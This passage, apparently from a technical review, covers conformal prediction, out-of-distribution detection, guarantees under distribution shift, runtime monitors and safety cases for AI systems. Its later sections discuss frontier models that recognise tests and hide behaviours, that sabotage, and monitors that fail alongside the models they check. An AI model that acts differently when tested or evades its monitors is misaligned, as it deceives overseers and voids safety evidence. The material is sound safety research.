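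Several papers try to relax the condition. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) compares two fixes. One replaces each example's loss with the worst loss it would have at any more cautious setting, which keeps the guarantee but can make the method far too cautious. The other applies the same correction to the average loss, which is less cautious, but its guarantee holds only in the limit of a large sample. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) shows that the original proof depends on stability, roughly that no single example changes the chosen setting in a way that matters, so other stable procedures can also control risk. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) bounds selective risk and coverage together, which stops a system from meeting its error target by accepting almost no inputs.

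### Averages and single inputs

Conformal coverage is an average over inputs. Barber and colleagues give the example of a doctor who tells each patient what range of results to expect from a drug. The ranges could be right for 95% of patients overall and for none of those under 25, as long as they were right for enough older patients.

A patient would prefer a 95% guarantee for people with exactly their own characteristics. Vovk in 2012, and Lei and Wasserman in 2014, proved that no useful method can provide this without assumptions about the data, because its ranges would have infinite expected length at almost every input. The ranges must be this wide because the relation between inputs and answers could jump at exactly the new input, and a finite sample would not reveal the jump. Returning every possible number 95% of the time and nothing the other 5% meets the requirement but gives the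 patient no information.

The proof applies to inputs that vary continuously, so no exact input repeats. If the input is only a patient's blood group, the doctor can collect many patients from each group and calibrate separately for each.

Barber and colleagues asked whether a weaker guarantee would be possible, with 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least 10% of patients. A simple way to achieve this is to widen the ranges until they miss only 0.5% of all patients. Then, even if every miss falls in one such group, that group's error rate is at most 5%. Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do substantially better if the guarantee must cover every conceivable group and every distribution, so the doctor has to use ranges wide enough for 99.5% coverage.

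The result doesn't apply if the groups are fixed in advance. A laboratory can calibrate separately for each hospital or stain, which gives each its own guarantee. It can also ask for coverage among similar inputs, meaning those within some distance of a central point, but this takes a lot of data when the inputs have many dimensions. In the tissue network's 512-number representation, 255 labelled examples would be too few to improve on the inefficient solution. The theorem that guarantees nearly the best possible ranges of this type would require roughly a million, depending on a constant the paper doesn't specify.

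Another option is to assume that the answers change smoothly with the input. Single-input coverage is then achievable in the limit of unlimited data, but not exactly for any finite sample. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) reviews other compromises, including a method that assumes the calibration scores come from a mixture of distributions and gives approximate guarantees.

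### When two relations fit the same data

These guarantees all apply only to new inputs from the same source as the labelled ones. For an input from elsewhere, the training data may be consistent with more than one possible answer. In the earlier linear example, one relation that fits the training data gives 3 at the input (3, 0), and another gives 2. The model predicts 3, which is right under the first relation and wrong under the second. A success predictor that has only the training data, the model and the new input must give the same score in both cases.

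Suppose, as in the no-free-lunch theorems, that every way of labelling the unseen patches as healthy or cancerous is equally likely. The model then has a 50% chance of being right on each patch, whatever score the patch gets, so every success predictor has an expected AUROC of 0.5.

The premise is that no relation is more plausible than any other, which nobody believes about tissue. Any assumption that rules out some relations can make prediction possible again. For example, suppose the answer changes by at most 1 for each unit of distance between inputs. The nearest training input to (3, 0) is (2, 0), which has the answer 2, so the true answer at (3, 0) is between 1 and 3. The model's prediction of 3 is therefore off by at most 2.

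The tissue network remained fairly accurate at the second hospital, and Pizzochero and Ratti take this as a sign that it had learned regularities that hold at both hospitals. This is a reason to expect some success at a third hospital, but it does not bound the error there, because the third hospital's slides may differ in a way that the first two hospitals' slides did not.

### Learning to detect unfamiliar inputs

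*Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) proved that no method can learn, in general, to flag every input from a new source, which an operator might otherwise do to avoid the problem. In the paper's setting, a learner trains only on familiar inputs and then receives a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar ones in unknown proportions. Detection is learnable if, with enough training data, the error rate approaches the best that the allowed classifiers could achieve, whatever the distributions of familiar and unfamiliar inputs are.

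One obstacle is that familiar and unfamiliar inputs can overlap. Suppose faint patches are equally common in the familiar hospital's slides and the unfamiliar hospital's. If 1% of incoming patches are unfamiliar, accepting a faint patch is better, and if 99% are, flagging it is better. The training data are identical in both cases, so the learner cannot determine which to do.

Detection can remain unlearnable even when the two sources never produce the same input. Fang and colleagues proved this for classifiers of limited complexity that can accept infinitely many inputs and could flag any of them. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves similar results for AUROC, which measures performance across all thresholds, so the difficulty is not just in choosing one.

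*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) removes the limit on the classifier and assumes only that the two sources do not overlap. It shows that no learner can then guarantee an error rate below p(1 − p), where p is the share of unfamiliar inputs. When p is 10%, this bound is 9%, hardly better than the 10% error rate from flagging nothing.

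Stronger assumptions make detection possible:

- **A gap between the sources.** If every unfamiliar input is more than a known distance from every familiar one, the learner can accept anything within that distance of a training example. It then never accepts an unfamiliar input, and it flags fewer familiar ones as the training data grow. If the familiar inputs also lie in a region of known size, Garov and Chaudhuri can say in advance how much data is enough.
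- **Smooth densities.** If the sources do not overlap and the probability density of one of them changes gradually, with a known limit on how fast, a learner can succeed without a gap.
- **A finite number of possible inputs.** A sufficiently large network can then learn to detect inputs from a source that does not overlap. Digital images technically qualify, but a colour patch of 96 by 96 pixels consists of 27,648 numbers with 256 possible values each. The theorem promises success only with enough data, which could be far more than anyone will ever collect.

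The gap assumption fits photographs of house numbers shown to a network trained on animals and vehicles. It fits badly when the unfamiliar inputs look like the familiar ones. The gap must also exist in the representation the detector uses, and the network that gave dogs and cats overlapping representations had none. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may do well in practice because the benchmarks have convenient properties. If so, detectors may not do as well on an untested source.

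### Guarantees under distribution shift

Recent methods for shifted data replace exchangeability with other information about the new inputs. The simplest is a limit on how much the distribution has changed. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) proves that a shift of at most ρ in this distance reduces guaranteed coverage by at most ρ, so a 90% guarantee becomes 75% if ρ is 0.15. In *C-GRPO* (2026), thresholds calibrated on GSM8K mathematics problems for a 7-billion-parameter language model stayed above a similar bound on other subjects, including very hard science questions. But when old and new inputs barely overlap, ρ is close to 1 and the bound gives no useful guarantee. Estimating ρ from unlabelled inputs also misses any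 change in the correct answers.

Another approach gives calibration examples more weight if they resemble the new inputs. Suppose faint patches make up 10% of the calibration set and 40% of the patches in use. Each faint calibration patch gets a weight of 4, and the others each get 0.67. Weighting restores the conformal guarantee if the weights are exact, the calibration set contains every kind of input that occurs in use, and the relation between inputs and answers has not changed.

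*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) tested 12 methods on seven engineering datasets, with a target of 95% coverage. When the test data came from the same distribution as the training data, the conformal methods covered at least 94.6% on every dataset. Under the hardest shifts, such as predicting the strength of concrete older than any in the training data, average coverage fell to between 40% and 75% for the 11 methods that always return a range.

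The other method used weights and could decline to answer. Its coverage stayed near 95% on the inputs it answered, but it declined 85% of inputs on average. Exact weights did not help, because too few calibration examples resembled the new inputs. On the concrete data, coverage was only 67% even on the inputs it answered. Lawal and colleagues found that ensembles ranked their errors correctly under hard shift but made the ranges too narrow. Tuning did not fix this, since improvements on the original data barely correlated with improvements under hard shift. A score can therefore still help decide what to check first after its guarantee has failed.

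Declining most inputs is safe but may leave the system of little use. *Certify or Refuse* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) examines when an operator can promise both a maximum selective risk and a minimum coverage on shifted inputs. The operator judges risk using labelled examples from the original source, and coverage using unlabelled inputs from the new source. If the operator knows only a limit on how much more common any kind of input has become, no procedure can certify every achievable promise, however much data it has.

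A workable version requires the operator to divide the inputs into groups in advance and to assume that only the sizes of the groups change. In 1,024 simulated settings, the procedure certified 583 when it was given the exact weights but only 8 when it had to estimate them. None of these certificates was false. On a real shift, from questions about Wikipedia to questions about news articles, the procedure certified nothing.

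In *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026) instead calibrate on labels that the model itself assigns to unlabelled inputs from the new source. They prove bounds that depend on the model's original loss and the size of the shift. On three image collections, their method recovered some of the lost coverage but returned larger sets of labels.

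*SHIFT-JEV* sets a separate threshold for each known source of inputs. For unknown sources, it uses the stricter of two thresholds, one certified on ordinary data and the other on two deliberately different datasets. This makes the system more conservative after a shift, but the certified error rate still holds only if the shift is no worse than those in the two datasets.

If the true answers arrive soon after each prediction, a system can correct itself without any assumption about the distribution. Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, use adaptive conformal prediction, which adjusts the allowed miss rate after every step:

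next rate = current rate + γ × (target − miss)

Here "miss" is 1 if the last range failed to contain the truth and 0 otherwise, and γ sets the size of the adjustment. Each miss makes the next range wider. With a target of 10%, a starting rate of 10% and γ of 0.05, the observed miss rate after T steps is within 19/T of the target. After 1,000 steps, it must be between 8.1% and 11.9%. After 100 steps, it could be as high as 29%.

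Lin and colleagues applied the method to predicting collisions of small race cars. They predicted collisions directly instead of flagging unfamiliar inputs, because a system may cope with unfamiliar inputs. In simulation, their controller still balanced a pole on a cart, on average, after the pole's mass changed. However, the guarantee only limits how often misses occur over the long run, so they may all occur in the minutes after conditions change, when a warning would matter most.

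The true label of a tissue patch does not arrive automatically, so a laboratory would have to pay for it. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) describes a system that requests labels for randomly chosen recent inputs and computes an upper bound on current selective risk. The bound is valid whenever the operator checks it, so the operator can stop using the model as soon as the bound exceeds the limit. Its precision still depends on the number of labels, and showing that the error rate is below 1 in 1,000 would again take thousands of labels in each new period.

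## Using input-level predictors in a deployment safety case

With a proven limit on the error rate, an operator knows at most how often a model will be wrong on the inputs it accepts, as long as those inputs come from the same source. The operator still has to decide who handles the flagged inputs, how much harm the remaining errors could do, and when to stop trusting the limit. Engineers in nuclear power, aviation and other hazardous industries answer such questions in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use and setting.

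### Claim, argument and evidence

The British nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, after a 1957 fire at its Windscale site (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025, *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*). The regulator sets a safety goal, and the company must show that its system meets it. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts: the scope in which it holds, the objectives the system must meet, the arguments that it meets them, and the evidence for those arguments. Reviewers assume that the system is unsafe until the arguments convince them otherwise.

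A safety case needs an argument as well as test results. For example, a laboratory that reports an AUROC of 0.9 for its success predictor still has to explain why ranking image patches that well keeps missed cancers below an acceptable number.

Engineers work out the acceptable number from the hazards. Habli and colleagues give the example of a satellite that uses a neural network to detect wildfires. The network could miss a fire, or report one that does not exist and send crews to the wrong place, so the requirements limit both kinds of error. The system must find 95% of the active fires in the satellite's images and raise no more false alarms than an existing service, which averages 52 a month. A success predictor likewise needs limits on both the failures it misses and the correct outputs it flags.

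Habli and colleagues acknowledge that little solid evidence shows safety cases make systems safer, and that producing them can become a paper exercise. An official review made the latter criticism after the Royal Air Force lost a Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan in 2006.

### The argument a predictor would support

Suppose the pathology laboratory wants to claim that its tissue classifier is safe enough to screen patches at one hospital. An argument based on a success predictor would have four premises:

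1. The predictor flags inputs on which the model's output lacks support.
2. Every flagged input goes to a fallback that handles it safely, such as a pathologist.
3. Errors on the unflagged inputs are rare enough for this use.
4. All of this stays true after deployment.

The laboratory can test the error rate on unflagged inputs directly, with labelled patches and one of the statistical bounds, but the bound covers only patches like the labelled ones. Even if the bound is good enough, it still matters whether the flagged patches really lacked support, because flagging unsupported inputs is meant to protect the laboratory from patches that nobody sampled, such as those with a new stain. That protection is much harder to test than the error rate.

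A short formula shows how the parts combine. Let e be the share of all inputs that the model gets wrong, s the share of those errors that the predictor flags, f the share of all inputs that it flags, and b the fallback's error rate on flagged inputs. Then

errors that get through = e(1 − s) + f × b

In the earlier example with 10,000 inputs, the model was wrong on 5%, and the predictor flagged 80% of the errors and 13.5% of all inputs. The missed errors come to 1% of all inputs. If the pathologist misreads 4% of the flagged patches, that adds 0.54%, for a total error rate of 1.54%. If the pathologist misreads 30%, the total is 5.05%, slightly worse than the model alone.

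### Failures that look well supported

Even a perfect measure of support would miss some errors, because networks can also fail on well-supported inputs, such as the birds in flight that they mistook for aeroplanes.

The errors that a predictor fails to flag may be the most harmful ones. A bound on selective risk counts every error equally, but a missed tumour does more harm than a false alarm that a second test would correct. If missed tumours are 2% of the errors on ordinary patches but 40% of the unflagged errors, the overall error rate can fall while the danger hardly changes. A safety case therefore needs a separate limit for each hazard, with enough labelled examples to support each limit, and these examples are hardest to collect for rare hazards.

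### Fallbacks and false flags

The safety of a fallback depends on what the system does when it stops relying on the model. SMIRK, a research prototype that brakes for pedestrians in a driving simulator, shows how a fallback can be unsafe. To make a complete safety case feasible, its developers limited the operating conditions to a single-lane rural road in clear daylight, a speed of at most 70 kilometres per hour, no other traffic and no more than one pedestrian.

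When SMIRK's radar detects an object that the car would hit within four seconds, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. If it finds one, a second network checks whether the image resembles the training data, and a set of rules rejects absurd detections, such as a pedestrian in mid-air. The car brakes only if the detection passes both checks, so a flag from either one prevents braking.

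Cancelling braking for flagged objects is sensible if the main danger is braking hard for a traffic cone. But if the flagged object is a person who looks unusual, the system won't brake for them. SMIRK is a driver-assistance system, so the driver can still brake, but has little time to react when a collision is less than four seconds away. The same flag would be more dangerous in a driverless car.

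The choice of test inputs matters here too. SMIRK's developers generated 4,928 scenarios with pedestrians and 100 with unfamiliar objects (spheres, cubes, cones, pyramids and cylinders). They kept a child and a road worker out of the development data and used them only for the final verification. This is a fair test of whether the system recognises new kinds of pedestrian, but five geometric shapes are a much weaker test of how it would treat unfamiliar objects on a real road.

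A fallback also needs enough capacity. If the laboratory processes 10,000 patches a day and flags 1,350, a pathologist who spends one minute on each flagged patch needs 22.5 hours. After a batch of harder patches, the same predictor might flag 2,400, which would take 40 hours. The workload is therefore highest on the days when the model is least reliable. When failures are rare, nearly all flags are false, and the pathologist might start to confirm the model's output without looking closely. This would increase b in the formula even though the predictor had not changed.

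Some conditions impair both the model and the fallback. Fog can hide a runway from both the camera and the pilot, and a blurred patch is hard for both a model and a pathologist to read. A developer should measure the fallback's error rate on flagged inputs, because it is likely to be higher than the fallback's usual error rate.

### Runtime monitors in aviation

Aviation and car engineers use the term "runtime monitor" for a predictor that checks a system in use. Habli and colleagues describe a widely used design that switches from the AI component to a simpler conventional one when the monitor reports poor performance. They note that this is difficult for an image classifier because nobody knows the correct label at the time.

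Monitoring often begins with the system's operational design domain. In its 2024 guidance on machine learning, EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, defined this as the conditions, including environment, location and time of day, in which developers designed a component to function as intended.

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) tested three monitors on a small network that locates the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The first checks whether the aircraft's position and angles are within the stated operating conditions. The second measures four properties of the image, such as brightness and the amount of edges, and flags values that were extreme or absent in the training images. The third flags an image when the network's internal features fall outside the range computed from correct detections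 in training.

The researchers tested the monitors on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that were not in the training data. They counted an image as an error if the network missed the runway, reported a false one, or placed its box too inaccurately. The figures below follow from their results.

| Monitor | Images flagged | Errors caught | Error rate on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
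| Operating conditions | 21% | 23% | 19.6% |
| Image properties | 19% | 20% | 19.9% |
| Internal features | 11% | 20% | 18.1% |
| All three | 41% | 48% | 17.7% |

The three monitors together caught 48% of errors by flagging 41% of the images, whereas flagging the same number at random would have caught about 41%. Most of the improvement came from the monitor of internal features, which on its own kept 89% of the images with an error rate of 18.1%. Adding the other two monitors lowered the error rate by only 0.4 points and reduced coverage to 59%.

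The comparison is a little unfair to the monitor of operating conditions. The safety case makes no claim about the network's output when an aircraft is outside the permitted approach, so the monitor is right to flag such a case even if the network finds the runway. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors reject too many images for use in safety-critical systems, but they chose simple monitors to illustrate how the three kinds fit together, and better ones may exist.

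They then degraded the images with blur, fog, brightness changes and noise. With mild noise, the network was still right on 68% of the images, but the monitor of image properties flagged 99.8% of them. With the heaviest noise, the network was wrong on 82% of the images. The monitor of internal features caught only 6% of these errors and flagged 46% of the correct outputs.

That last result is an example of a model and its monitor failing together. The monitor uses features that the network computes, so noise that causes the network to make an error can also cause the monitor to miss it. The monitor caught 20% of errors on ordinary images but only 6% on noisy images, where errors were four times as common. A safety case that multiplied the network's error rate on noisy images by the monitor's miss rate on ordinary ones would underestimate how often errors go undetected.

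The monitor of image properties flagged every image with heavy noise because it does not depend on the network. Using monitors that work in different ways is therefore worthwhile, but it does not catch every error. With medium frosted blur, the two image-based monitors together caught only 29% of the errors.

The study also shows that written operating conditions are hard to enforce. The conditions exclude fog, but the monitor that checks them had no weather data, so it could not detect fog. Only 64% of the public dataset's training images met the conditions for position and angle, so the researchers had to remove the rest before training.

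### Keeping the argument valid

A safety case has to remain true for as long as the system is in use. Hodge and colleagues recommend that developers monitor the assumptions they made at design time and write down beforehand what to do immediately after an alert, how to assess the effect, and how to fix the cause. If the laboratory's predictor normally flags 13.5% of patches but flags 25% one week, the laboratory should find out why before it continues.

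A steady flag rate is much weaker evidence that nothing has changed. The correct answers can change while the inputs stay the same, which engineers call concept drift. If pathologists adopt a new definition of a cancerous patch, the slides and their distances to the training data stay the same, but some of the model's outputs are now wrong. In *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, a review of 136 studies, Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025) note that operators often lack true labels in use and estimate accuracy from changes in the inputs or outputs. Such estimates cannot replace a regular sample of labelled cases.

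Updates can also invalidate the safety argument, because a new camera, a retrained model or a different threshold changes the system that was tested. Distance scores that work on one network can fail on another, so the laboratory has to test the predictor again after each update, even if the new model is more accurate.

### General-purpose models

These methods are easiest to use when a system has a narrow task. Hodge and colleagues point out that the operating conditions of a car that can drive itself anywhere cover the whole real world, so almost nothing is outside them. General-purpose language models are in a similar position. Buhl and colleagues expect that these models will usually be widely deployed, with many users who can ask for almost anything.

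Safety engineers treat safety as a property of a system in a particular context. Habli and colleagues observe that developers rarely specify a context for general-purpose models, and that the debate about their safety has therefore shifted to capabilities, such as whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Buhl and colleagues sketch a capability-based safety case, which argues that a model is too weak to cause a catastrophe even if it tries. This argument does not require predicting whether the model will succeed on any particular input.

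Their sketch also shows why a predictor could not support such a case alone. As an illustration, it deems a model unacceptable if its yearly probability of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths is one in 10 million or more. If a model receives a billion requests a year, and a single unflagged failure would be enough to cause the event, the chance of such a failure per request would have to be below one in 10 quadrillion (10⁻¹⁶). Showing this by testing would take about 30 quadrillion inputs without a failure. In reality, a bad answer would lead to a catastrophe only after many further steps and the failure of other safeguards, but the safety case then depends on those safeguards.

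A safety case for a current model can no longer rely much on the model's capabilities being weak. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the company's models as of summer 2025 posed a very low but not fully negligible risk of taking harmful actions on their own initiative that would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) reports that the analysis took six months and identified nine representative routes to catastrophic harm. Bowman found that the usual division into arguments from capability, alignment and control was inadequate for models that can already do dangerous things when nobody monitors them.

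Later Anthropic reports take a similar approach. The *Risk Report* (2026) bases its argument about sabotage partly on prior expectations, drawn from experience with earlier models and from training incentives, and partly on an assessment of the model's alignment. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic lists internal monitoring, security controls and alignment audits as its safeguards. A success predictor would fit most naturally into monitoring, because monitoring deals with individual cases, while prior expectations and audits concern the model's general tendencies. It could be used, for example, to choose which of an agent's actions a person should review.

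*Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components* (Anthropic, 2024) outlines hypothetical safety arguments for models capable of causing a catastrophe. One relies on searching a model's activations for signs of deception, another on having weaker but trusted models check its outputs, and the third on examining whether training rewards deception. The third argument has a gap, because a model may behave differently on inputs unlike those in training. Influence methods could show which training examples favour a worrying output, but not how the model would behave on untested inputs.

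In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticise frontier safety cases for concentrating on the decision to deploy. They compare this with aviation, where an aircraft is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, not because it survived test flights. Safety engineers first try to eliminate a hazard, then reduce its likelihood or severity, and finally document the remaining risk, which a named person or organisation has to accept. A success predictor reduces risk late in this process. If the tissue laboratory knows that faint patches cause errors, it should first try to collect more such patches for training, then use a flag for the errors that remain.

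### Long tasks, recognised tests and private data

False flags accumulate when an agent works through many steps. If a monitor has a 1% chance of wrongly flagging each correct step, independently of the others, it will interrupt about 39% of 50-step runs in which the agent makes no mistake. At 5% per step, it will interrupt about 92% of them.

Stopping can also be unsafe. If an agent is moving a company's records to a new database, stopping halfway may leave both databases incomplete. The developer would have to divide the task into stages that the agent can undo, and place the checks before each step that it cannot undo. A flagged chatbot answer is easier to handle, because the operator can withhold it or send the question to a person.

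All the evidence about unflagged errors comes from tests, and a model that recognises tests may behave differently in them. Habli and colleagues list the ability to hide behaviours during testing among the capabilities of frontier models that are worrying in any context. If a model did this, test and deployment results would not be exchangeable, and adding more test inputs would not fix the problem. A bound calculated from 3,000 tests without a failure would then apply only to the model's behaviour when it detects a test. An assessor or probe trained on the same outcomes would learn to predict that behaviour too.

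Developers can make tests more realistic, for instance by building them from real requests, but realism alone may not prevent misbehavior in real use. If a model receives a thousand real requests for every test and cannot distinguish them, it can still infer that any given request is almost certainly real. A model that would misbehave only in real use could then misbehave on nearly all requests, including the tests, where the developer could see it. Realistic tests are therefore useful for catching such a model, provided there are enough of them to include the rare opportunities for serious harm.

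A cheaper precaution is to have a separate, trusted model flag requests that are unlike anything in the tests and send them to a person. A novelty score suits this purpose because the aim is to identify requests the evidence doesn't cover, rather than to predict whether the answer is right. This would work only if such requests are rare, and it would let reviewers read private conversations.

Outside reviewers also lack the training data needed to compute distance scores, document counts and influence functions, because leading developers keep it private to protect their competitive position and sources and to limit legal claims. A developer could run the calculations itself and publish only the scores, but reviewers would then have to trust that it had searched all the relevant data. Assessors that use only questions and past results don't need the training data, but they do not measure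 support in it.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's pilot report with access to unpublished evidence and judged the cuts in the public version justified on balance (METR, 2025). Since October 2026, some METR staff have also had employee-like access at Anthropic. Evaluators in that position could check a claim about support in the training data only if they can access the data or a tool for searching it.

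### How much weight a predictor can carry

Habli and colleagues note that adding a monitor may allow less demanding requirements for the AI model itself. The predictor's catch rate determines how much less demanding. If t is the highest acceptable share of inputs that are both unflagged and wrong, and the predictor catches a share s of the errors, then

highest acceptable error rate of the model = t / (1 − s)

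Suppose t is 1 in 1,000. If the predictor catches 80% of errors, the model can be wrong on at most 1 input in 200. At the 48% catch rate from the landing study, the limit is about 1 in 520. At the 6% catch rate under heavy noise, it is about 1 in 940, so the model has to be almost as accurate as it would without the predictor. A cautious developer would use the lowest catch rate measured in any condition that could occur, and would also subtract the fallback's own errors from t.

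The strongest argument against relying on a predictor is that its catch rate is easiest to measure on familiar inputs, where the safety case needs it least, and impossible to measure on kinds of input that nobody has thought of. Adding a predictor can even make a system less safe if the developer then accepts a weaker model or the operator checks fewer outputs because the predictor is in place.

An input-level predictor can play a supporting role in a safety case because many of its benefits do not depend on guaranteed accuracy. Habli and colleagues describe a score for how common an input is in the data, which correlates with the chance of misclassification. During development, low scores help engineers find groups of rare examples and collect more of them. In use, the operator can show the score next to the model's prediction for a person to consider. If the score fails to flag an error,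 the system is no worse than it would be without the score, as long as the person does not treat a high score as proof that the output is right.

Functional attribution could have a similar role in a security check, because it detected planted backdoors that other methods missed. Its weaker results on ordinary unfamiliar images matter less there, since the check would cover only backdoors, and other safeguards would cover the rest.

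Where engineers can state a hazard as a rule, a direct check is often better than any prediction of success. Habli and colleagues describe a model that recommends drug doses for patients with sepsis. It recommended a sudden large change in dose in 35% of cases, while doctors made such changes in 3%. The researchers changed the model's inputs and penalised large dose changes during training, which reduced the model's rate to 8%. A hospital could also block any large change until a doctor approves it, whether or not the patient resembles those in the training data. The success predictor would then be needed only for wrong doses that no simple rule can identify.
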